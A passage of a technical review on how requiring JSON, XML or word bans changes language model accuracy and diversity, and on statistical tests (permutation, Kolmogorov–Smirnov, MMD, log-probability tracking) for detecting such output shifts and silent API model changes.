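Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found more consistent losses on harder tasks. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. In one condition they requested the format in the prompt, and in another they also enforced it with a decoding mask. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

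| Model | Accuracy in free form | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
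| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Their accuracy averaged 61.5% in free form, 57.3% with a format request, and 55.7% with both the request and the mask. The request lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and the mask by another 1.6, so correcting the distortion that masks introduce could recover only a small part of the loss.

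In some cases, the mask matters much more than it does on average. For maths in JSON, it raised the average loss of the open models from 6.6 points to 11.0. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on maths when the mask enforced XML. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training covered enforced JSON but not other enforced formats.

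A sceptic can accept this split and still doubt that the format causes the loss. The free-form prompt contained only the task, while the other prompts also included worked examples, a description of the format's grammar, or both. No condition added the same amount of text without requiring a format, so the 4.2 points include any effect of a longer prompt.

Scoring can also create an apparent loss. Lee and colleagues first marked the maths answers with a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the key. It rejected "10%" where the key had "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the key had "3,5,7". Such errors were more common in structured answers. When a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, the average loss on maths dropped from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss came from the marking.

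Sampling variation probably explains many of the changes on individual questions. Of the questions that the open models answered correctly in free form, they got 24.1% wrong when asked for a format. At an average accuracy of 61.5%, that is about 15% of all questions. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so roughly 11% of all questions must have changed from wrong to right. A second free-form run would show how many answers change in each direction without a format request.

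The sceptics' most obvious objection on writing tasks is that the markup itself may lower a judge's score. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX commands and had the text judged again. Qwen3-8B's quality score was 51.5 in free form. It was 13.7 points lower with the LaTeX commands in place and 10.1 points lower with them removed. Most of the loss was therefore in the prose, although this prompt, too, was longer than the baseline.

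### A prose prompt with the same demands

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, added the missing control. The short prompt asked the model to think step by step and give a number. The JSON prompt, at 1,774 characters, also asked it to restate the problem, list the known values, anticipate pitfalls and check the result by another method. The control prompt made nearly the same requests in 1,280 characters but let the model answer in prose.

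On 100 hard maths problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 62.3% with the short prompt, 53.7% with the prose control and 34.3% with JSON. So 8.6 of the 28 lost points came from the longer and more demanding prompt, and 19.3 from the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7%, 80.7% and 52.5% under the same three conditions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that were easy for all four of Fan's models, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points and XML by at most 8, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These small effects agree with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

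However, a limit on answer length caused Haiku's large loss. Fan limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit the limit before they were finished. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku solved 84.0% in JSON, more than it had solved with the prose control at the lower limit. Running the control at the higher limit too would show whether JSON itself lowers Haiku's score. GPT-4o-mini's answers never reached the limit, and its score rose only from 34% to 36% when Fan raised the limit. A format-specific loss is therefore well supported only for GPT-4o-mini.

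Fan also varied the schema. The table shows the share of the hard maths problems that each model solved.

| Required output | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format | 92.3% | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Answer only | 91.7% | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| Reasoning and answer | 95.7% | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Approach, steps and answer | 93.7% | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
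| Full schema | 93.0% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

GPT-4o probably collapsed with the answer-only schema because that schema leaves no room for reasoning, not because of JSON. When the schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, no model lost more than a point. Fan explains the losses under larger schemas by arguing that a model that must keep track of brackets, quotation marks and the order of fields has less capacity left for the problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes a similar argument about models with fewer than three billion parameters, for which following a schema can be a large part of the task.

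Spare capacity is hard to measure independently of the losses it is supposed to explain. Haiku and Sonnet solved nearly the same share of problems with the short prompt, so accuracy alone would not have predicted that Haiku would do so much worse. Fan proposes answer length as another measure. On 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet's median answer had 94 tokens and Haiku's had 665. But a model that writes long answers is also more likely to hit a token limit, and hitting the limit was Haiku's main problem.

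Sonnet's result with the full schema is also less reliable than it looks in the table. When Fan repeated this condition later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed stable. He attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers and keeps the original figure. But a server change that lowers scores only with the full schema would make the model sensitive to format. On the later figures, Sonnet loses about 30 points and no longer counts as a model that resists the effect of format.

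### Separating reasoning from formatting

If writing in a format interferes with reasoning, a model that reasons first and formats afterwards should regain the lost accuracy. In a two-pass version of their experiment, Lee and colleagues had the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy over one pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model write hidden reasoning before a formatted answer helped in 43 and hurt in 11. The format request was still in the prompt during this reasoning, so a longer prompt alone can't easily explain the original loss.

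The two-pass result overstates the recovery, though. On average, the converted answers were about two points more accurate than the baseline free-form answers, and for OLMo-3.1-32B on science questions the difference was eight points. Changing the format shouldn't make an answer more accurate, so the second call may also let the model complete or correct its answer, which would help even without a required format. A suitable control would be to ask the model for a second version in ordinary prose.

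Fan's version used a single two-phase prompt, with reasoning in its own phase. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to the 59.6% it reached without a format. But the two-phase prompt also replaced the full schema with a three-field one. With a similar three-field schema and no separate reasoning phase, Haiku had scored 86.0%, so the smaller schema could account for its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini had scored 47.1% with that schema, so the smaller schema could account for about half of its gain and the separate reasoning phase for the rest.

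### A change without any reasoning to disrupt

A format can also change answers that require no reasoning. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models 30 requests such as "Name a tree" and one to "Pick a word". The baseline asked for just one word, and the JSON version asked for the word in a field. Parikh measured how unusual each answer was by its surprisal, −log₂ q, where q is roughly the share of the other models' answers that match it. An answer has a surprisal of 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and 2 bits if a quarter do.

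When the models answered in JSON, average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so their answers became more alike. Asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 64% of the time instead of 41%, and the number of different words they chose fell from 52 to 36. Enforcing the format during generation lowered surprisal by only another 0.03 bits in the 36 models that allowed it. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that most of the effect comes from asking for the format.

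The other formats served as controls. XML lowered surprisal about as much as JSON did. YAML and CSV (a simple table format) had no reliable effect, and a request to put the answer in square brackets raised surprisal by 0.13 bits. The CSV request was the longest, so length can't explain the pattern. The size of the schema can't explain it either, because every version asked for a single word. Parikh suspects the main cause is training to use software tools, in which models learn to answer in JSON and XML. But he tried only one wording per format, so some of the differences could come from the phrasing.

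The models vary widely around the average. Taken individually, only 6 of the 44 changed significantly, and all 6 became less distinctive. A model can still change sharply on a particular question. In 20 runs of each prompt, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. An accuracy test would not detect this change, because cerulean and blue are equally correct answers.

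### Which models resist

Lee and colleagues found that the three newer closed models lost almost nothing when the prompt requested a format. Neither closed developers' training nor the size of their models explains all the evidence.

GPT-5-nano is also closed, and it lost 5.2 points, while its successor, GPT-5.4-nano, gained 2.5. Most of the newer model's gain came from the logic puzzles, where a field for reasoning seems to have helped it work more carefully. Training is a likely reason for the improvement between versions, although OpenAI could also have changed the model's size, which it doesn't disclose. A closed model's results also depend on the schema. Haiku did slightly better with the formats that Lee and colleagues used, but much worse with Fan's full schema. These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues' formats had only fields for reasoning and an answer, and Haiku also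 did well with that schema in Fan's test.

The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable model Fan tested, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition maths problems when it answered in JSON. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The drop was statistically significant only when Fan pooled these problems with a set of science questions after seeing the results, and it lost significance when he added a third, much harder set. The drop is a reason to test strong models on harder problems, but it is not yet good evidence that JSON makes them less accurate.

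Within the open Qwen3 and OLMo model families, larger models lost less than smaller ones. But Qwen3-32B lost more than OLMo-3-7B, which has less than a quarter of its parameters. Yuan and colleagues found format effects in 7 of 24 scenarios for small models, compared with 5 of 48 for GPT-4o. The largest of the small models, gpt-oss-20b, was more robust than the rest. They also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently resilient.

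Bans on words and punctuation, by contrast, affected the larger model more. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that comprehensiveness fell by 25.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 34.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version. So a model that stays accurate in a required format may still write much less complete answers under a ban.

Instruction tuning may matter more than model size. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that enforced formats often helped base models but frequently harmed instruction-tuned ones on text-generation tasks. Similarly, under word bans, tuned models generally lost more than their base versions.

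### Controls for a convincing study

The prompts below, which are based on these objections, would separate the effect of the format from its side effects. Each row except the two baselines adds an instruction of about the same length to the same question.

| Condition | Added instruction | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | The usual answer |
| Irrelevant instruction | "Write in English and use the ordinary Latin alphabet." | The effect of any added instruction |
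| Matched control | "Explain your reasoning first, then state the answer." | The effect of the requested content |
| Constraint | "Reply in JSON with the fields 'reasoning' and 'answer'." | The effect of the format on top of that |
| Baseline repeated | None | Changes on the server during the test |

The irrelevant instruction should require something that the answer would do anyway, such as avoiding the word "walrus" in an answer about encryption. Qi and colleagues used reworded questions, which controlled for length but did not add an instruction. Suppose that answers average 600 tokens at baseline, 570 with the irrelevant instruction, 500 with the matched control and 420 with JSON. Of the 180 tokens lost, 30 would come from adding any instruction, 70 from the requested content and 80 from the format. This assumes that the effects add up, which is worth checking by combining the irrelevant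 instruction with the format.

**Graded strictness** tests whether a stronger constraint has a larger effect. Fan's schemas differed in strictness, but also in length, from 73 to 1,774 characters, and in how much content they required. A cleaner series would keep the fields the same and request labelled paragraphs, then Markdown headings, then JSON, then JSON with a mask. For a banned word, the series could be instructions to use "however" sparingly, at most once, or not at all. If the mildest instruction shortens the answer as much as the full ban does, the cause is more likely to be the mention of a rule than the difficulty of obeying it.

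**Removing the constraint** means running the baseline again in a new conversation after the constrained prompts. If the answers don't return to their original length and accuracy, something other than the constraint has changed. Repeating the baseline isn't always enough. In Sonnet's later results, accuracy without a format stayed stable while the score with the full schema fell by 30 points. Alternating between the two conditions throughout the test, and repeating both on another day, would reveal this kind of change. Asking for an unconstrained answer in the same conversation is not an equivalent test, because the model can still draw on the constrained answer it just wrote.

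## Is the change larger than sampling variation?

Running the baseline twice can reveal a change on the server, and it also shows how much two sets of answers differ by chance. Sometimes a constraint's effect is obviously larger than that. In the response-collapse experiments, the judge preferred Llama's baseline answers over its constrained ones 97.5% of the time, whereas two baseline answers in random order would each win about half the time. Most markers shift much less, so researchers need a statistical test.

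Many of these tests come from people who check whether an online service still runs the model it advertises. They look for a change in the model rather than the prompt, but they face the same statistical problem of deciding whether one output distribution could have produced both samples of text.

### Comparing the baseline with itself

Suppose the length of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 150 tokens. If a researcher randomly splits 200 baseline answers into two groups of 100, the groups' average lengths will differ by less than about 42 tokens in 95% of such splits. So if 100 answers written under a ban on "however" are on average 30 tokens shorter than 100 baseline answers, chance could explain the difference, but it would not be enough to explain a difference of 80 tokens.

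Comparing two baseline samples also checks the test itself. Most tests produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. A researcher who reports a change whenever p is below 5% should get a false alarm in about 5% of baseline comparisons. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared eight models with themselves and got false alarms in 4% to 7% of cases, close to the intended rate. If the rate had been 20%, a "significant" difference between constrained and baseline answers would have been weak evidence of a change.

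### Shuffling the labels

The permutation test applies this idea without collecting extra text. If the constraint has no effect, the labels "baseline" and "constrained" are arbitrary, and swapping them among the answers should produce differences as large as the real one fairly often. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the difference T between the two groups, for example in average length.
2. Pool all the answers and deal them at random into two new groups of the original sizes.
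3. Compute the difference again, and repeat the shuffle B times.
4. Count how many shuffles gave a difference at least as large as T.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

Rauba and colleagues use this version, in which the added ones count the real grouping. This keeps p above zero, because a limited number of shuffles can't justify a value of zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.001.

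Suppose three baseline answers have 640, 610 and 580 tokens, and three constrained answers have 520, 490 and 450. The groups don't overlap, but there are only 20 ways to split six answers into two labeled groups of three. The actual split and the same split with the labels swapped both give the largest difference, so a two-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 2/20, or 10%. With three independent answers per condition, this test can never reach the 5% threshold. With four, there are 70 possible splits, and the p-value can be as low as 2.9%.

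The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires the answers to be interchangeable if the constraint has no effect. Using several answers to the same prompt can violate this requirement. The test detects only what T measures. If T is the difference in average length, the test will miss the effect of a constraint that makes all answers equally long without changing the average.

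### Testing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) test compares the whole distribution of a feature rather than its average. Let F_A(x) be the share of baseline answers whose value is at most x, and F_B(x) the same share for constrained answers. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|, over all x.

If 30% of baseline answers and 55% of constrained answers have at most 400 tokens, D is at least 0.25. With n independent answers in each group, D will exceed about 1.36 · √(2/n) by chance alone in 5% of comparisons. This threshold is 0.19 for 100 answers per group and 0.018 for 11,000. The test can detect a change in spread or shape as well as in the average.

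The K–S test is weak at detecting rare events, though. Suppose a constraint makes the model refuse 2% of requests with a single short sentence and otherwise changes nothing. The gap D is then about 0.02, and the test would need about 9,000 answers per condition to detect it half the time. Counting refusals directly would usually reveal the change with 500 per condition. The K–S test also compares only one feature at a time, so it can't detect a change in how two features go together, such as long answers that used to contain lists and no longer do.

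Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, used the test to tell language models apart. They had five older OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 texts per model. For each text they computed features such as word count, share of long words, variety of vocabulary, emotional tone and perplexity under another model, GPT-2. When they split each model's texts into halves of 11,000 and compared the perplexity of the halves, D was at most 0.015 and no comparison was significant. Between different models, D ranged from 0.18 to 0.52.

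A more demanding experiment simulated a model update during text collection. It compared two collections that each mixed texts from an older and a newer model, one with slightly more from the newer model. With 11,000 texts per collection, word count detected a three-percentage-point difference in the mix in 97% of cases, but never a two-point difference. With 22,000, it detected a two-point difference in 84% of cases. Word count did better than any of the psychological or readability measures. Measures of analytical style and reading ease almost never detected these differences, although some of them could distinguish the two models' unmixed texts.

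Dima and colleagues also tested a change in the prompt by having Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with an ordinary system prompt and 3,000 more with an added line telling the model to ignore the statement "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment fell from 0.584 to 0.420, a difference that chance would almost never produce. But an added line about being the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered sentiment, to 0.480, so much of the shift probably came from adding such a line, whatever mood it named. Identifying which part of a prompt changed the outputs therefore requires a matched control in addition to the K–S test.

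### Comparing whole texts

Choosing a feature requires a guess about what will change. Gao and colleagues avoid this by comparing the texts themselves with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, which is a rule k(y, y′) that scores how similar two texts are. For baseline distribution P and constrained distribution Q,

MMD = E[k(y, y′)], both from P + E[k(y, y′)], both from Q − 2 · E[k(y, y′)], one from each,

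where E is the average over random pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the total is zero. Suppose that two baseline answers have a similarity of 0.30 on average, two constrained answers 0.34, and one of each 0.25. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.50 = 0.14.

Their preferred kernel is based on the Hamming distance. It counts the positions at which two texts have the same token:

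k(y, y′) = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ},

where the term for position i is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. Dividing by the number of positions puts the score between 0 and 1, as in the example. A stricter kernel that scores 1 only for identical texts would in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but in a small sample no two long answers are identical, so it has nothing to count.

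The MMD with a Hamming kernel can miss a change in output, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" half the time, and under a constraint it answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. The two conditions have no answer in common, but the MMD is zero because "yes" and "no" each appear half the time at both positions in both conditions.

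The score has two further weaknesses for measuring the effect of constraints. Deleting "However," from the start of an answer shifts every later token, so two answers with otherwise identical wording may hardly match. Late in a long answer, even two baseline texts rarely have the same token at the same position, so a change confined to the last paragraph barely affects the score.

### Testing commercial services

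To measure how sensitive the test is, Gao and colleagues altered models in known ways. Some versions were quantized, storing their numbers less precisely to save memory. Others carried a watermark, a slight preference for certain tokens that lets software recognise the text later. Each version wrote ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages. With these 250 texts per version, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations, where power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists.

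The test's power varied widely between models. It always detected 8-bit quantization in Llama-3 70B but did so only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, barely above its false-alarm rate. It detected 4-bit quantization, a cruder compression, in Google's Gemma-2 9B 12% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" from 250 texts may therefore mean only that the test rarely detects that kind of change. The same applies when a constraint appears to have no effect.

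In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes these models, so the researchers could run them on their own computers for a baseline. They counted a service as different only if its output differed from both the full-precision model and a common half-precision version. They repeated each test on ten samples and required a significant result in at least half of them. Eleven of the 31 services differed by these criteria, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

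The test doesn't identify the cause of a failure, which could be quantization, a different temperature or an added instruction. For example, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B gave unusually similar continuations of a text about a book of film interviews. All three printed examples name the same publisher and year, while the baseline examples vary. This suggests a narrower output distribution but doesn't show what narrowed it.

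### Comparing meaning

Rauba and colleagues compare answers by meaning, so that "We suggest radiation therapy" and "Radiation therapy is suggested" count as nearly the same. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The researchers then collect one set of similarities between every pair of baseline answers, and another between each baseline answer and each answer to the changed prompt. If the change has no effect, the two sets should have similar distributions.

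The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, measures the gap between the two collections of similarities. Shuffling the answers between conditions and recomputing all the similarities gives a p-value. Shuffling the similarities directly would be wrong because they aren't independent. With 20 answers per condition, the 190 baseline pairs and 400 mixed pairs all come from just 40 answers, and one odd answer affects every pair that contains it.

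The main demonstration adds a role such as "Act as a doctor" to a medical question. For GPT-4, the divergence was 0.20 to 0.25 for four medical roles and 0.32 for a comedian, and only the comedian result was significant. The non-significant values are far from zero because two small samples never match exactly. Chance alone often produces a divergence above 0.2, so not all of the 0.32 can be attributed to the role.

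The result also depends on which embedding model and distance measure the tester chooses. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with one embedding model, but all four did with each of three others. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with energy distance also made all four significant. Rauba and colleagues stress that comed and child roles usually cause larger shifts than doctor roles whichever method they use, and their tables mostly support this. But whether their method detects any change from "Act as a doctor" depends on these choices. When testing a constraint, it would be safest to choose the embedding model and distance measure in advance, or to report the result under several choices.

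Comparing meaning can also miss the changes that a word ban causes. If the model replaces "however" with "but" and changes nothing else, the embeddings will hardly change. Counting the two words would reveal the substitution.

### Many answers to few prompts

All of these tests can give false confidence when a few prompts supply most of the answers. Suppose that a marker, say a bulleted list, appears in 12 of 100 baseline answers and 24 of 100 constrained ones. The standard test for two proportions divides the difference by its standard error. The combined rate is 36/200, or 0.18, so

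z = (0.24 − 0.12) / √(0.18 · 0.82 · (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.2.

If the constraint had no effect, a z this far from zero would occur about 3% of the time, so the difference looks significant. But the formula assumes 200 independent answers. Suppose instead that the researcher used 10 prompts for the baseline and 10 different ones for the constraint, with 10 answers to each. Some questions invite lists and others don't, so answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If the correlation between them is ρ and each prompt has m answers, then n answers carry as much information as

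n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, that is 100 / 3.7, or about 27 per condition. The value of z falls to about 1.15, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time. By bad luck, the constrained condition may simply have received more of the questions that invite lists.

Collecting more answers to the same prompts hardly helps. Even with a thousand answers per prompt, ten prompts give no more information than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent answers. Using 100 prompts once each would bring z back to 2.2 without requiring more answers.

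Using the same prompts in both conditions helps too, because a question that tends to produce lists then raises both counts. How much it helps depends on whether the constraint affects all prompts similarly. The table gives the result for the same counts, 12 and 24 out of 100, under four designs with ρ = 0.3.

| Design | Equivalent independent answers per condition | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts per condition, one answer each | 100 | 2.2 |
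| 10 different prompts per condition, 10 answers each | 27 | 1.15 |
| Same 10 prompts in both, effect varies somewhat between them | 77 | 1.9 |
| Same 10 prompts in both, equal effect on each | 143 | 2.6 |

(The third row assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the prompts' underlying rates with and without the constraint.) In the best case, using the same prompts with and without the constraint removes the differences between questions altogether, making the comparison more precise than it would be with 100 independent answers.

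The right test depends on whether the two conditions used the same prompts. If they did, the researcher should compute the difference for each prompt and test whether the ten differences are consistently above or below zero. A permutation test can do this by swapping the two condition labels for a whole prompt at a time, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements. If the conditions used different prompts, the researcher should shuffle the condition labels across prompts, giving all of a prompt's answers the same label.

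The study by Dima and colleagues is an extreme case because all 9,000 of its book reviews came from the same one-word request, "book". The test gives a very precise estimate of how the added lines affect responses to that request, but it can't show whether they would affect film reviews or emails.

### Forty markers, two false alarms

A researcher who doesn't know what a constraint will change may test many markers, such as commas, dashes, lists, sentence length, and dozens of words. If the constraint does nothing, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 40 tests produce two on average. This average holds even if the markers are related, as commas and sentence length are. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

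The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 40 markers, each p-value must be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which requires a z of about 3.2 instead of 2. The list marker in the example would not meet this threshold even if all the answers were independent. By Rauba and colleagues' formula for the extra sample size, a study with 40 markers needs about twice as many answers to keep 80% power for an effect of the same size.

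They tested eight roles on nine models, and 18 of the 72 combinations were significant at the 5% level. If roles had no effect, about 3.6 would be significant by chance, so roles clearly affect some of the answers. But after a correction for all 72 tests, at most two would remain significant, both for the comedian role. The other 16 may include several real effects, though identifying them would require new data.

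Combining the tests is another option. Dima and colleagues tried Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from k tests as

Ψ = −2 · Σ ln pᵢ

and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three tests with p-values of 0.10 each give a combined p of about 0.03, so several weak signs can add up to a significant one. This works only if the tests are independent. If the three features always move together, they amount to one test and the correct value is still 0.10. Dima and colleagues combined word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, which they call "arguably independent". Their version of Bonferroni, which reports a change if any feature passes the corrected threshold, did equally well and doesn't need that assumption. Both were slightly less sensitive than word count alone, but nobody would have known in advance that word count was the best choice.

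The researcher can also search half of the prompts for promising markers and then test only the best one on the other half. The search can be as broad as the researcher likes, because a marker that stood out by luck has no advantage in the second half.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove this variation. In the Thinking Machines work on server grouping, 1,000 runs of the same prompt through a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues note in *DiFR* (2025). They list several causes besides the grouping of requests, including different graphics processors and software versions. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and which ones they use can depend on the other requests the server is handling.

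Fixing the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random draws, doesn't remove this variation either. Karvonen and colleagues had a trusted copy of a model replay a text with the same seed, predicting each token from the ones before it. More than 98% of the predicted tokens matched the text. That is enough for checking a text token by token, but when a model writes freely, a single mismatch can change the rest of the answer. If each token had a 99.5% chance of matching, independently of the others, only about 8% of 500-token answers would be identical.

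So repeated runs are still necessary at temperature 0, but they are a poor substitute for more prompts. Most of the answers to a prompt will be nearly identical, so the correlation ρ is close to 1 and ten answers give little more information than one. Gao and colleagues add that a test at temperature 0 compares only the most probable tokens. A constraint that lowers the probability of a list from 90% to 60% could leave the temperature-0 answer unchanged, although users at normal settings would see a third fewer lists.

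### Silent updates

A provider can also change the model unannounced during an experiment. If a researcher collects the baseline on Monday and the constrained answers on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the constraint. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 service-years, or slightly more than one per service per year. A model is unlikely to change during a one-day experiment, but it may well have changed since a baseline collected six months earlier.

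Hourly monitoring is affordable because their method needs only one token. They send the prompt "x" and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens, which some services report. These fluctuate between identical requests, so the researchers average ten responses from each period and compute

S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test gives the p-value. To find out how large S becomes by chance, they compared each of five open models with itself 1,000 times. They then altered the models slightly, in some cases with a single step of further training.

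For each method, the researchers calculated the probability that an altered model would score higher than the original compared with itself. Guessing would give 50%. The probability was 91.5% for log probabilities and 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $146 with the older test. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

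*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text. The researchers search for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that give more than one answer. These prompts are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose two tokens have the same raw score, and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of requests would reveal the change. The researchers report that most commercial services they tried had such prompts, and that the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

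Either method could run alongside an experiment on constraints to warn of an update. They are less suitable for measuring the effect of the constraint itself, because they use only the first token and respond strongly to changes that no reader would notice. A faulty update may also reach only some users. A series of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected at most 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Alternating baseline and constrained requests spreads such a fault over both conditions.

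Two other recent tests could be more useful for comparing the answers themselves. Karvonen and colleagues describe one of them, a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues. It takes one answer per prompt from a service and ranks it among about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model, by the probability that the copy assigns to each. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely. Using one answer per prompt also avoids correlated answers.

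*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses embeddings to find each baseline text's nearest neighbour among all the other texts. With 100 baseline and 100 constrained texts from the same distribution, about 50 baseline texts should be nearest to another baseline text. If the constrained texts form a separate group, that number approaches 100. The method takes less computation than MMD, especially when the baseline sample is small. But it was designed to detect false statements and machine-written text, and nobody appears to have tried it on constraints.

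### Detectable changes and large ones

A p-value depends on both the size of the change and the size of the sample, so it doesn't measure either one alone. In the study by Dima and colleagues, the "darkest and saddest" line shifted the reviews' average sentiment by only 0.29 standard deviations, but the p-value was about 10⁻²⁶ because each condition had 3,000 reviews. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a reader who took one review from each condition and guessed that the gloomier one came from the altered prompt would be right roughly 58% of the time.

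A difference large enough to matter can also be statistically non-significant. In the example with lists, the constraint doubled the marker's frequency, from 12% to 24%, which would matter to most users if it were real. With 27 independent answers per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 32, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The interval shows that the study was too small to distinguish between them, which reporting only "not significant" would hide.

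Gao and colleagues use the MMD itself to measure the size of a difference, and compare it with the differences between other models. The distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the published version was 0.03, about the same as between the published version and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The effect of a constraint could be compared in the same way. If banning "however" moved a model's answers further than replacing the model did, the ban would have changed much more than the use of that word.

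A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming problems, MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between services. Some pairs produced very different text but solved almost equally few problems, because incorrect programs can differ widely from one another.

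## Where in the text does the change begin?

A significant difference between two sets of answers shows that a constraint had an effect, but not how it worked. The point where constrained and unconstrained answers first differ can help explain it. But two answers often diverge early by chance, and one early difference can change everything after it. To find where a constraint acts, researchers must therefore either hold the text fixed or remove the randomness.

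### What each view predicts

Suppose a researcher generated each answer twice using the same random numbers, once without constraints and once with "however" banned. The explanations differ on where the two answers should first diverge.

| Explanation | Where the two answers should first differ |
|---|---|
| Decoding mask | At the first "however" in the free answer, or nowhere if it has none |
| Competition | Mostly where semantic pressure is high, such as the start of a contrasting sentence |
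| Switch to another kind of answer | Within the first few tokens, even if the free answer never uses the word |
| Exact conditioning | Possibly at the first token, if some openings lead to "however" more often than others |
| Longer prompt or other side effect | Possibly at the first token, but just as often with a matched control |

Three of the five explanations allow a change at the first token, so an early change alone doesn't settle the matter. Its size can rule out exact conditioning, though. Let b be the baseline violation rate and F any feature of an answer, such as a bold title at the start. The share of baseline answers with this feature is

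P(F) = (1 − b) · P(F | compliant) + b · P(F | violating).

Exact conditioning keeps only the compliant answers, so the share changes by

P(F | compliant) − P(F) = b · [P(F | compliant) − P(F | violating)].

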